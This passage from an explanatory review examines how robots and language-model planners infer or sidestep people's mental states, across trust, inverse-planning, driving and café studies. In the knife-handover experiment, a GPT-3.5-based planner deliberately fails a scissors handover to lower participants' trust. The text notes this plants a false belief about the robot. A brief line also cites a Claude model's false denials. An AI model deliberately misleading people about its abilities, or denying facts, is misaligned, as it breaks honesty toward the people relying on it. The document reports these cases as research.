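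FLAN-T5 needed both additions to reach that result. Adding sentences stating that trust had risen made no difference when the question was about her action, and asking about trust without those sentences added only 0.06. The sentences may have helped because they used the same word as the question, which would have little to do with reasoning about trust.

The test should have favored the trust planner, because the people in Chen and colleagues' simulation presumably decide according to the same trust model that the planner uses. GPT-3.5 matched the planner without access to that model or the data behind it. But each run lasts only five turns and contains one simple pattern, in which success makes the person less likely to step in. Only a longer or less regular interaction would show whether a running estimate of trust is useful.

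Zhang and Soh also didn't include a version in which the language model itself chose the object. Every planner in the table predicts something about the person and uses that prediction to work out the robot's best move. The GPT-3.5 result therefore suggests that a human model can work without inferring mental states, but it isn't evidence that a robot can plan without a human model.

### Passing a knife

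Trust is useful in the table-clearing task because the robot never fails. Zhang and Soh then ran an experiment with 65 people in which trusting the robot could be a mistake. A person is washing utensils. A robot arm can pass her a spatula, a whisk, a pair of scissors and a knife, or she can take any of them herself. A good handover earns a point and a bad one loses a point. The arm can handle the first three, but unknown to the participants, it always drops the knife, which loses 10 points.

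The arm couldn't warn anybody, but like the robot that Chen and colleagues simulated, it could fail on purpose, by offering one of the other utensils the wrong way round. Doing so loses one point instead of gaining one, so by these rules it is worthwhile if it makes people at least 20 percentage points less likely to let the arm pass the knife. The planner, which used GPT-3.5 with both trust additions, found this strategy. It passed the spatula and the whisk properly, and if the person had allowed both, it deliberately offered the scissors the wrong way round. A comparison robot passed everything in a fixed order, ignored trust and never failed deliberately.

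Of 33 people, 21 (63.6%) let the comparison robot pass the knife, while 9 of 32 (28.1%) let the robot with the planned behaviour pass it. The average score was −4.24 with the comparison robot and −1.88 with the planned behaviour (p = 0.042). Of the 20 people who saw the deliberate failure with the scissors, 18 took the knife themselves.

Most of the nine cases where the planned behaviour failed came from one wrong prediction. Five people had stepped in to take the whisk. The model predicted that someone who didn't trust the robot with a whisk wouldn't trust it with a knife, so the robot went for the knife next, and all five let it. They explained that the knife's handle was like the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder to pass. Their trust depended on the object's shape, which the language model's prompt didn't include, so a more accurate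 estimate of their overall trust in the robot would not have helped.

The experiment does not show how much the model's predictions contributed, because the two robots differed both in whether they took trust into account and in whether they ever failed on purpose. A robot that predicted nothing and always fumbled the scissors might have done just as well.

For safety, participants also watched recorded clips and chose their responses in an online-style survey instead of standing next to the arm. People near a real robot holding a knife might well step in sooner, which would leave less misplaced trust to correct. The trick also gives people a false belief about how well the robot handles scissors. Zhang and Soh mention verbal communication as an alternative for future work.

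### Letting a language model supply the hypotheses

These planners use a language model's predictions to choose the robot's next action. Inverse planning can use the same kind of prediction for its likelihoods, with ordinary code applying Bayes' rule. The model can also list the hypotheses, such as what the woman at the drawer might want.

Gelpí and colleagues built such a system in 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the main language model. To infer what someone likes to eat from the way they walk through a set of rooms, it works as follows:

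1. GPT-4o writes 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, such as "prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican". In the main test, each starts with a probability of 5%.
2. At each step, the model receives the person's position and what is visible from there. For each hypothesis, it reasons about what someone with those tastes would do and gives a probability for every available move.
3. Once the person has moved, the software updates the probability of every hypothesis with Bayes' rule.

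In the first test, there were three restaurants, and at the start the person could see only that the Chinese one was open. She walked on until she could see that the Japanese restaurant was closed, then turned round and ate at the Chinese one. The natural explanation is that she wanted Japanese food most and Chinese food next. The system gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, when asked for the final probabilities directly, gave it 1.2%, down from the 5% it started with. A prompt to reason step by step raised this to 11.9%. ReAct, a general method that alternates between reasoning and acting, reached only 3.7%, and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its earlier attempts, reached 0.3%. Both raised the probability that she preferred Chinese food, because she ended up eating it.

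The system also responded correctly when she took the same walk but the Japanese restaurant she turned away from was open. The probability that she liked Japanese food best then fell to 0.3%.

In another example, Carol wants to plan a surprise party for her colleague Alice and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but on three of the four occasions she eats something else because of illness, where she is, or what is available. The system put 37.1% of its probability on the two correct hypotheses. When the language model judged directly, it put 4.7% on them and 62.2% on plain or comforting food. This is only one scenario, but a household robot could easily make the same kind of mistake, such as concluding that someone likes soup because she ate it all week while she had a cold.

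A robot whose only hypotheses are tea and medicine can't infer that the woman wants scissors. Having a language model write the hypotheses makes this failure less likely, since scissors are an obvious thing to keep in a drawer, but the model can still leave the true goal off its list. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may generate stereotyped hypotheses. In the kitchen, the robot could predict that an older woman is looking for medicine before she has touched anything.

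### Choosing which mental states to include

The restaurant system always infers preferences because its designers chose that target in advance. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the knife experiment, designed AutoToM to select what to infer automatically.

AutoToM first has a language model extract a timeline of events, actions and remarks from a description of the scene. The language model then proposes the smallest set of mental states that might answer the question, such as what the person saw and what she believes. It suggests a few possible values for each and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the software computes the answer from those. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable, such as a goal, or includes an earlier moment from the timeline, and tries again. The test for stopping is

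utility = −*H* − 0.02 × *n*

where *H* is the entropy of the answer and *n* is the number of mental variables. AutoToM accepts the answer once the utility reaches −0.693, which is the value for a coin toss with no variables at all.

One of AutoToM's examples is another case of a belief that is no longer true. A florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey sneaks in and damages them without her noticing, and she starts making a bouquet from them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first attempt includes what she saw and what she believes but not what she does, and the answer remains uncertain. AutoToM then adds her action. Someone who thought the roses were ruined would be unlikely to put them in a bouquet, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97. That gives an entropy of 0.135 and a utility of −0.195, and AutoToM stops.

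With two possible answers and three variables, this rule accepts an answer at a probability of about two thirds. That may be fine for a quiz question, but it is far too low for a robot about to hand someone a pill. The rule also cannot account for how harmful a mistake would be.

### What the inference step adds to the same language model

The jump from 1.2% to 48.4% in the restaurant test came from several changes at once. Gelpí and colleagues separated their effects by testing seven language models on ten walks and comparing the answers with those of an exact calculation. With the full system, the answers correlated significantly with the exact ones for all seven models. The number fell to three when the language model did the final arithmetic itself, to two (both versions of GPT-4o) when it had to go through the whole procedure in a single response, and to zero without the procedure.

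Having to consider every hypothesis separately helped GPT-4o, but doing the arithmetic in code made no measurable difference (p = 0.96). Two of the smaller models, Mixtral and Gemma 2, did significantly better with the arithmetic in code. This fits the table-clearing result, where the weaker model also gained more from extra structure, though of a different kind.

On MMToM-QA, a harder benchmark, the task is to infer what someone searching an apartment is trying to find. The full system answered 67.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. More than half of the gain came from cases in which the person updates a belief along the way, where the score rose from 2.7% to 80.4%. The published examples offer two answers, so a score of 2.7% means that GPT-4 was consistently misled. In cases where the searcher has a false belief, which are the most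 like the moved medicine, the system scored only 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4. People scored 76.7%, and an older inverse-planning system with a much weaker but specially trained language model scored 68.0%. Listing hypotheses and applying Bayes' rule evidently isn't enough if the model poorly estimates what a mistaken person would do.

AutoToM improved on GPT-4o over a wider range of questions. In an early version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. But AutoToM did slightly worse on some easy questions. It correctly answered 93% of the questions about where an object really was, while GPT-4o answered all of them correctly. Making AutoToM consider a full set of mental states for every question lowered its average to 72.0%, and making it always use the entire timeline lowered it to 78.0%. Each answer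 took about 30 calls to the language model. In the version published at the end of 2025, AutoToM also outperformed large reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The models tested dated from around the start of 2025 and included OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Much stronger ones have appeared since.

All of these benchmarks test whether a model can infer a mental state or make a prediction based on one. Unsurprisingly, a procedure for inferring mental states helps with that, but the results don't show whether it would help a robot that has to act. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this with a simulated helper that watches another character do household tasks, such as setting a table, and tries to speed them up. They kept the helping software the same and varied the source of its guesses about the character's goal. The tasks went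 27.7% faster with AutoToM's guesses, compared with 6.8% with guesses that GPT-4o made directly and 6.3% with random guesses.

So a stated goal helped very little when GPT-4o simply wrote one down, but quite a lot when a more careful procedure produced it. Adding "first say what the person wants" to a prompt may therefore not be enough to make a robot more helpful. But every helper in this comparison acted on a stated goal, and a more relevant competitor for a robot would have been a next-action planner that went straight from the scene to a helpful action.

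The block-building study by Mangalindan and colleagues compares the full robot with a version that has the same planner but no estimate of its partner's goal. The full version makes this estimate with two kinds of calls to GPT-5.4 nano. For each picture the person might have been given, one call predicts the moves someone with that picture would plausibly make. Another rates how well these predictions fit the moves the person has made so far. The ratings replace the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, so the system doesn't have to compute an optimal plan for every candidate picture. A conventional program then checks that any move the robot proposes is physically possible.

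The software's estimate started at 25% for each of four candidate pictures, including one that no participant ever received. The software updated the estimate every other step, and people finished in about five steps, so a typical game allowed only two updates. The average probability of the correct picture rose with both. The estimate had little time to affect the game, so a saving of 1.2 steps is rather impressive if it is real, but it may not be, since there were only five participants and no significance tests. The estimate also went to both the planner and the software that talks to the person, so any benefit could have come from better moves or from better conversation.

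The people probably did much of the coordinating themselves. When Mangalindan and colleagues had two language-model players build together in simulation, the pair finished only six games out of ten within the 15-step limit. When a language model built with a person, the two finished every game, with or without the estimate.

A third robot in the study used a policy from reinforcement learning, with no language model. Two such policies had trained by playing together many times, and in simulation they finished all ten of their games in an average of five steps. When the policy played with people, four of the five participants gave up in frustration, and average trust fell from 68.6 before the experiment to 57.1. The policy didn't estimate its partner's view of the situation, but neither did the simpler language-model planner, with which everyone finished, so the missing estimate can't explain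 the failure. The policy more likely failed because it had only learned to work with another policy like itself, while the language model had learned from text written by people.

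## The argument that robots need not infer mental states

When people built block structures with a language-model robot, they finished every game whether or not the robot had an estimate of their goal, probably because they did much of the coordinating themselves. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, published in April 2026, Jung argues that people understand one another mainly through this kind of coordination, and that engineers should build robots to take part in it rather than to infer people's hidden mental states.

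Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics, but he argues that it suits only some social situations, so robots designed around it will reach a plateau. He also thinks that researchers who have already moved to data-driven methods lack a conceptual foundation for their work.

### Three assumptions about understanding people

Jung attributes three assumptions to the theory-of-mind approach:

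- **Inside-out.** Meaning starts in a hidden mental state, which causes behaviour that other people then have to decode. An engineer who accepts this gives the robot a model of what goes on inside people, and designs its gestures to reveal what goes on inside the robot.
- **Mentalizing.** An observer can understand behaviour only by inferring or simulating what lies behind it. All the work of understanding then falls on the observer, and taking part in the exchange adds nothing.
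- **Sufficiency.** The behaviour and its surroundings already contain everything an observer needs. If a robot misunderstands someone, it must have had too little data.

Jung finds the last assumption both in the classic false-belief task, where a child interprets a story without taking part in it, and in software that interprets people from the outside without estimating their mental states. So a system can drop one of these assumptions and keep another.

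The argument is only partly right about inverse planning, which does treat understanding as inference. But in Baker and colleagues' formula, a person's belief depends on what she could see, so the meaning of her behaviour comes from the situation as well as from her mind. The method also does not require a passive observer, since a robot can ask a question and update its estimate from the answer.

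In another false-belief experiment, the one by Buttelmann and colleagues with the toy caterpillar, the children did take part. Jung could cite the girl who opened the old box after telling the man that the toy had moved, because her telling him this changed what his pulling at the box meant. But it changed the meaning by changing what he knew, so the interactional and mental-state explanations fit this case equally well, as they probably do in many everyday cases.

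### A wave in a hallway

In Jung's main example, someone approaching in a hallway raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the theory-of-mind account, the observer recognizes a wave, infers that the person intends to greet them, and waves back.

His alternative draws on two bodies of research. Conversation analysts study how each turn in an exchange shows the speaker's understanding of the previous one. Researchers on participatory sense-making, a theory Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo set out in 2007, hold that understanding emerges as two people continually adjust to each other, and that their exchange can take a course of its own.

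On this view, a raised hand has only what Jung calls "meaning potential". It will probably turn out to be a greeting, but nobody can be sure until they see what happens next. If a woman raises her hand, a robot waves back, and she smiles and walks on, they have exchanged a greeting. If she looks past the robot at a friend, the wave was for the friend. If she says "Wait", she was asking the robot to stop.

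The robot therefore doesn't have to determine the meaning before it acts. Jung borrows a distinction from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio between pragmatic actions, which change the world, and epistemic actions, which reveal information. He wants robots to treat everything they do as both. For example, waving back continues the exchange and tests whether the person was greeting the robot.

The idea that a wave has no settled meaning until someone responds is hard to accept literally. If the woman was waving at her friend, she was doing so before the robot waved back, which is why the robot's wave was a mistake. Engineers need only the weaker claim that an observer often can't tell what a gesture means and that responding is an easy way to find out.

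Jung's other everyday example is saying "thank you" after a kind gesture. He suggests treating the words as the most plausible response to the situation instead of as an effect of gratitude. This is a good argument against giving a robot artificial emotions to make it polite. But the argument concerns only the robot's own gratitude, so it doesn't show that the robot can ignore what the other person thinks. If a woman holds out a cup, "thank you" is the right response when she is giving it to the robot, but it would be odd if she wanted the robot to hold it while she ties her shoe.

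### What language models add to the argument

Jung presents language models as evidence that social interaction doesn't require mental-state inference. He writes that they produce sensible responses by "merely predicting the most plausible next action". His example from robotics is GenEM, the system by Mahadevan and colleagues that turned a language model's suggestions into nods and light patterns.

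GenEM chooses familiar gestures without a readable estimate of anyone's mental state. Jung makes the stronger claim that language models respond without inferring mental states at all. GenEM's gestures don't establish this, because the model may still track mental states implicitly.

Jung himself calls these planners' approach "not truly participatory". GenEM receives a description of a situation, works out a response and stops. It drops what Jung calls mentalizing but keeps what he calls sufficiency, the assumption that an uninvolved observer can derive the meaning. GenEM therefore can't show that Jung's own proposal works, because a GenEM robot doesn't learn what a wave meant from what happens after it waves back. Jung uses self-driving cars as his example of understanding through participation.

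### The driver's reward function

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) described a car that used its movements to influence other drivers. It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers by hand. Jung describes the work as "modeling social dynamics rather than internal states".

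The method doesn't fit the second half of that description. Sadigh and colleagues modelled the driver as a planner with a reward function, which gives a score to each thing she might do. They obtained it through inverse reinforcement learning, a way of working out from people's behaviour what they seem to be trying to achieve. In slightly simplified notation, the poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* gives the calculation as

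*h*\*(*a*) = argmax*ₕ* *R*ₚ(*s*, *a*, *h*)

*a*\* = argmax*ₐ* *R*ᵣ(*s*, *a*, *h*\*(*a*))

where *s* is the situation, *a* is what the car does, *h* is what the driver does, and *R*ₚ and *R*ᵣ are the person's and the robot car's reward functions. For each manoeuvre, the car works out the driver's best reply and then picks the manoeuvre whose reply suits it best.

Models of this type "assume that human behavior is 'driven' by an underlying reward function", according to *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021). The function is a weighted sum of features, *R*ₚ = Σ*ᵢ* θ*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ*. Researchers choose the features φ*ᵢ* in advance and learn each driver's weights θ*ᵢ* from her behaviour.

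In an example with invented numbers, a car edges towards a driver's lane. The driver's penalty is 2 points for braking, which loses time, and 6 points for carrying on, which is risky. If better actions are exponentially more likely, as the poster also assumes, she will brake about 98% of the time, so the car can merge. A car that treated her as a moving obstacle would expect her to carry on, and would wait behind her.

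When researchers learn a reward function beforehand and the car never updates it, one could reasonably defend Jung by saying that the function only summarizes how drivers move, without describing their minds. That defense doesn't work for the follow-up, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018). There the car estimates something about the particular driver, such as her driving style or how attentive she is, and the researchers themselves call this her internal state. The car makes small movements to see how she reacts, which worked significantly better than estimating her state just by watching.

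In the invented example, suppose that a distracted driver would brake only 20% of the time, and that the car starts with an 80% probability that this driver is paying attention. If the car edges over and she doesn't brake, that probability falls below 10%, and the car should stay where it is. The movement is exactly the kind of epistemic action Jung recommends, but it gives the car an estimate of her attention.

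So whether a robot estimates mental states and whether it learns by taking part are separate design choices:

| | Interprets from the outside | Acts partly to see how the person responds |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the person's mental state | The food-truck model by Baker and colleagues | The 2018 car; the simulated arm by Chen and colleagues that reached for a can to test a person's trust |
| Produces no such estimate | GenEM | What Jung proposes |

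The driving work is good evidence for having robots participate in interactions, but it does not show that a participating robot should stop estimating people's mental states. Jung also acknowledges that such methods have so far covered only narrow tasks, such as changing lanes or handing over an object.

### Whether greetings generalize to the moved medicine

Returning a wave is an almost ideal case for a robot that acts first and learns from the response. A mistake causes only a moment's awkwardness, and the woman reacts within a second or so. Because she knows whom she was waving at, the robot can learn from her reaction whether the wave was meant for it.

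The same is true of part of the moved-medicine case, because the woman knows what she wants. If the robot says, "Your medicine is in the cabinet now", and she answers that she is only making tea, the robot learns her goal. Jung's criticism of the sufficiency assumption is right on this point, since the robot might never have learned her goal by observing her for longer.

The location of the medicine is different, because the robot is right about it and she is wrong. Suppose whoever moved the medicine left a similar-looking bottle in the drawer. The robot holds the drawer open, she takes the wrong bottle, thanks the robot and leaves. Every response fits the one before it, and nothing in her behaviour prompts a correction. The robot could prevent the mistake only by using what it saw while she was away.

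Jung could reply that the robot's history with her and the kitchen is part of the interaction, and that mentioning the swap is the appropriate response to the situation. A planner might learn to do that without estimating her belief. But its response would still have to depend on whether she saw the swap, at least where telling someone who already knows would do harm. So smooth coordination alone is not enough to evaluate such a planner. Jung's position allows for this, since he says that theory of mind explains some situations, and a mistaken belief about medicine may well be one of them.

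Elmadagli and Renoux go further and argue, for different reasons, that social robotics should abandon theory of mind altogether. They object that psychologists defined the capacity partly through its supposed absence in autistic children, which makes the definition circular and treats one style of social behaviour as the correct one. They also cite evidence that when autistic people do better on false-belief tasks, parents and teachers don't rate their social adjustment higher.

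Misreading autistic people is a serious problem for a robot that assumes everyone expresses frustration or interest in the same way. A next-action planner built on a language model can misread them too, because the actions it rates most plausible are those that are plausible for the people who appear most often in its training text. It would also have no stated assumption that someone could find and correct.

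### Designers who want an estimate

Other researchers still make mental-state inference a requirement. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) propose design principles for humanoid robots. In their section on social ability, they write that humanoids "need to infer human internal states", including people's knowledge, beliefs, goals, emotions, stress and workload. The robot then predicts what the person will do next and decides whether and how to intervene.

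Liu and colleagues want a robot to predict how a person would react to each thing it might do, and they describe people's expectations of a robot as something the two keep renegotiating, so they don't treat the robot as a detached observer. But they assert the need for mental-state inference without testing it. Their experiment applies Fitts' law, a formula for how long pointing movements take, to a robot's reaching. In one of their examples, a robot sees that its partner is still busy with the previous step and waits before handing her the next plate. The robot could do this without estimating her mental state, since it may be able to see from her hands that she is busy.

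Bauer and colleagues give a different reason for explicit theory-of-mind mechanisms: people need to understand robots. In the studies they review, participants found robots more helpful, socially competent and trustworthy when the robots reasoned about human beliefs. The review also cites a 2024 finding that language models weren't reliable at theory of mind, but that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

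These findings mostly concern people's impressions of robots, and only two of the eight studies reported at least 100 participants. A robot that seems more considerate because it reasons about beliefs may do no better than a good next-action planner, and the favourable ratings don't come from comparing the two. An explicit estimate of a person's mental state does give a robot something definite to cite when someone asks why it acted, provided that its explanation matches its actual reasoning.

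### Language models as placeholders

Jung sees next-action planners as an incomplete step towards a better foundation. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023), in *Scarecrows in Oz*, treat language models as placeholders in a robot until a better component is ready. The title refers to the brainless Scarecrow in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and to the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person supplies abilities that a robot lacks so that researchers can study something else.

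A student who wants to study moral reasoning in robots may first need software that turns spoken requests into logical formulas. The rules for this are hard to write, but a language model with a short prompt can stand in for the software. Williams and colleagues ask researchers who do this to report which model and prompts they used, what the risks are, and what it would take to replace the model later. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2025) report that language models still frequently serve as stand-ins of this kind, known as Scarecrows, in human-robot interaction.

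They worry that language models state falsehoods confidently, repeat stereotypes, and give different answers from one run or version to the next, and that nobody can see why. These problems are worse in a robot because people find robots persuasive. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but they still make false statements, as Claude Fable 5.1's denials about the private office show.

However, Williams and colleagues don't count a language model as a Scarecrow, or placeholder, if it is the best known method for a job and meets every need that matters to the researcher. By that standard, a next-action planner could become a proper solution without ever estimating a mental state. It would have to pass tests, including some where people know different things, because a few well-received gestures wouldn't show that it meets the standard.

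### What participation would demand of a planner

Jung proposes that robots learn policies for responsiveness, contingency detection and repair. He leaves open how to build them, but each requires a next-action planner to do something fairly specific.

Responsiveness depends mostly on timing. People usually answer each other in well under a second, and adjust while the other person is still speaking or moving. A planner that takes a picture, processes it for several seconds and then acts is too slow to do this, even if it chooses the right action. Engineers could use simpler software for quick reactions, such as looking up or pausing an arm, and leave slower decisions to the language model. They can also have the robot interrupt its movements so that the model gets a new picture, as *JustRUA* does.

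Detecting contingency means telling whether a person is responding to the robot or would have done the same thing anyway. A planner could compare two predictions:

p(*h* | *c*, *a*) / p(*h* | *c*, no action)

Here *h* is what the person did, *c* is the observed context and *a* is what the robot did. Suppose the robot says that the medicine is in the cabinet and the woman turns towards the cabinet. If she would do this 60% of the time after the remark and 5% of the time without it, the ratio is 12, and she was very probably responding. To judge this, the robot needs to predict her behaviour but not to estimate what she believes.

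When an exchange goes wrong, people repair it, for instance by rephrasing or correcting themselves. If the robot says, "It's in the cabinet", and the woman asks, "What is?", a language model that has the conversation in its context can easily answer, "Your medicine." Repair is harder when she only frowns, because the planner has to detect the frown, determine whether the robot or the empty drawer caused it, and keep a record of what the robot did a few seconds earlier.

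Researchers have seldom tested these abilities in autonomous robots. Heron and Lau (2026) note in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that studies of trust rarely use fully autonomous interaction. They ran an in-person pilot with no hidden operator and no scripted repair. The two larger studies most relevant to participation both used a hidden operator.

### A rubbish bin that approaches people

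In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) put a wheeled rubbish bin in a university café for five days. An operator sitting among the customers drove it up to people, sometimes deliberately intruding, to see how they showed whether they wanted it there. In 106 approaches, it met about 150 different people for an average of 13 seconds. Forty-two approaches ended with somebody throwing something away.

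The task suits Jung's argument well. Whether something is rubbish depends on its owner, so a robot can't tell by looking whether someone has finished with a half-eaten sandwich. It has to make itself available and see what happens. When the researchers labelled the recordings, they also found that "undecided" described the robot's choice to keep probing more than a hidden state of the person.

They then built software to make the operator's decisions:

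1. A simple detector looks for a shift in a person's gaze, or for the robot coming within 1.2 metres without one.
2. When it finds either, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, analyses a short video clip five times and describes the person's behaviour.
3. The model combines these descriptions and estimates whether the person wants to interact.
4. A further prompt uses the description and the estimate to choose whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing. If the analyses disagree too much, it keeps probing.

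Bu and colleagues tested this on 30 recorded encounters. The detector picked the right moment for 43 of 53 people, compared with 18 for a rule based only on distance. It called the language model 129 times, whereas checking everyone every two seconds would have taken 487 calls. Of the 108 clips with a gaze shift, the model described 65 accurately (60%) but chose the right action in 79 or 80 (73–74%), depending on how it combined the five analyses. It correctly handled 14 of the 17 clips where the robot came close without a gaze shift.

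The actions were probably more accurate than the descriptions because the model had only three actions to choose from. A model can miss a glance or invent a gesture and still detect that someone isn't interested. But it is hard to say how impressive 74% is, because a single expert, who had helped to label the data, judged whether the outputs were right, and the researchers tested no simple alternative such as always probing.

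Bu and colleagues present the system as a way to act appropriately without "explicit, domain-specific models of human intent". It has no hand-built model, but it does infer mental states explicitly. In the third step, the language model writes down an estimate of what the person wants, and the fourth step uses that estimate to choose the action. The researchers didn't test a version without the third step, so the results don't establish whether it was needed.

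The people in the recordings were reacting to a human operator's choices, so the recordings didn't show how people would respond to the model's. The model also judged each clip separately, without information from earlier ones. If someone waved the robot off and it stayed, the model would have no record of the first refusal when the second came. People partly make up for this because they tend to repeat and exaggerate a signal that a robot misses. In an actual café, that might make a mediocre planner good enough, though customers would find it somewhat frustrating.

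### A friendly robot that makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, used Pepper, a commercial humanoid, to test what happens when a robot gets a conversation badly wrong. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* gives the fullest description of the study. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". For the rest, it stayed still. A hidden operator followed a script in both cases.

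Each man had three rounds with the robot, each beginning with four minutes of small talk. He then chose one of three items to have on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different one. Then he ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing the robot's opinion. In the first two rounds, the robot behaved sensibly. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted him, and asked him to repeat himself.

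The robot's influence score, based on how often participants changed a decision to match its suggestion, fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after the errors, and trust also fell, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. The researchers also measured brain activity at the front of the head and saliva levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in areas that they link to reasoning about other minds. Higher oxytocin during these errors was associated with less trust and influence.

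Accounts differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports a faster and steeper decline with the expressive robot, while Drexel University reports a sharp drop for both robots. The researchers themselves, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The finding that errors reduce trust is therefore more secure than the claim that expressiveness worsens the loss. The errors also came last in the main experiment, when participants may have been tired, although Topoglu and colleagues found small effects in the same direction when they varied the order.

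The brain results don't settle whether people understand robots by reasoning about the robots' minds. Many demanding tasks activate the same brain areas, and the men's way of understanding Pepper doesn't determine what Pepper's software must compute about them. The behavioural results are more useful to a designer because they suggest that natural-looking nods, which language models can already produce, won't make up for interrupting people or talking nonsense.

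They also complicate the idea that a robot can act first and repair later. Conversation analysts regard asking someone to repeat themselves as an ordinary way to start a repair, but the researchers made it one of the robot's errors. Because the errors occurred together, we can't tell how much harm the requests did on their own. But a planner that relies on people to clarify what it has missed may gradually make them less willing to do so.

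## Whether predicting actions already requires tracking beliefs

People's actions depend partly on their beliefs, so a program that predicts those actions well may have to track the beliefs behind them in some form. Jung, however, treats prediction and inference as alternatives in claiming that language models respond sensibly without inferring mental states.

### What good prediction requires

Let *h* be what the woman in the kitchen does next, *c* the observed context and *m* her mental state. By the rules of probability,

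p(*h* | *c*) = Σ*ₘ* p(*h* | *m*, *c*) × p(*m* | *c*)

For each state she might be in, the right-hand side multiplies the chance that she would act this way in that state by the chance that she is in it, then adds the results. Inverse planning uses these terms, but a language model can learn the left-hand side directly without ever computing p(*m* | *c*).

Suppose the woman has said that she is going to take her medicine. With the invented numbers from the inverse-planning example, the two versions of the story compare as follows:

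| | She missed the move | She saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she thinks it is in the drawer | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Chance that she opens the drawer if she thinks so | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance that she opens the drawer if she knows better | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Overall chance that she opens the drawer | 0.73 | 0.09 |

A model trained on enough stories like these could learn 0.73 and 0.09 without computing the first row. But it can't give the same answer to both versions. If they were equally common, the best single answer would be 0.41, which is off by about 0.32 each time. Training penalizes such errors, which pushes the model to use the sentence that says where she was.

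The robot's best response also depends on whether she saw the move. In the earlier calculation, telling her about the cabinet was best if she had missed the move, and holding the drawer open was best if she had watched it. So a perfect planner can replace mental-state inference only in the weaker sense, because it needs no separate estimate of her belief but its behaviour must still depend on that belief.

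This applies only to differences in belief that affect what she does. If she wants a spoon, a predictor can ignore what she believes about the medicine. Real models are also imperfect predictors. A model might learn that people who were out of the room look in the old place, a rule that predicts both versions correctly. The rule fails if she was in the room but asleep, or if she was out but someone phoned to tell her.

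### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Researchers who study animals have argued about this distinction for almost fifty years. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called theory of mind a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them helps predict behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee videotapes of a person with a problem, such as being locked in, and she consistently chose the photograph of the solution, such as a key. But *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that this was a single, language-trained ape, who might have just associated doors with keys. *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) surveyed the research and concluded that it had made no substantial progress on whether apes have concepts such as "want" and "know".

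*Chimpanzee minds* describes the sceptical alternative, the behavioural abstraction hypothesis, which says that chimpanzees group what they see into categories such as "threat display", learn what tends to follow, and adjust their own behaviour. This leaves open whether they also think about mental states. Under Penn and Povinelli's definition, which Jung quotes, a system has theory of mind only if it predicts behaviour by postulating unobservable inner states that influence that behaviour. A model that had only memorized 0.73 and 0.09 would not meet this definition, even if its predictions were accurate.

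*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee prefers food that a dominant one did not see being hidden. Two explanations predict this choice, which makes the dispute hard to settle. The low-ranking chimpanzee may understand that the dominant one doesn't know about the food, or it may have learned that dominant animals go for food if they were facing it when it was hidden.

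No single test can separate mind-reading from behaviour-reading, because a mind-reader also has to start from observable cues, and for any one test a sceptic can write a rule that leads from those cues straight to the right response. Changing the cues is more informative. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives the example of a behaviour-reader's rule that a person will approach an object if her eyes are open and her body faces it. An unfamiliar barrier makes such rules less useful, but an animal that has experienced the barrier itself could work out what someone else can see. The dogs in the study did not use their experience this way. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* reports a more positive result with ravens, which could not have relied on a competitor's eyes or posture because the competitor was out of sight.

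The raven study also discusses Andrew Whiten's "intervening variable" criterion, which both sides might accept. Roughly, the test is whether many different cues affect a single internal state, which in turn affects many different responses. If the same state in an observer changed both when the woman saw the move and when she heard about it, and that state affected several of the observer's predictions about her, it would be a simpler explanation than a long list of separate rules.

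Tests of language models have the same weakness as tests of animals. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue that a correct answer is evidence of theory of mind only if the task requires it, and that even then the model may have used a coincidental pattern. They also note that the test questions usually make it obvious that someone's belief matters. A robot watching a woman open a drawer isn't given that information. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside an open language model, so they can look for Whiten's intervening variable directly.

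### Networks trained only to predict

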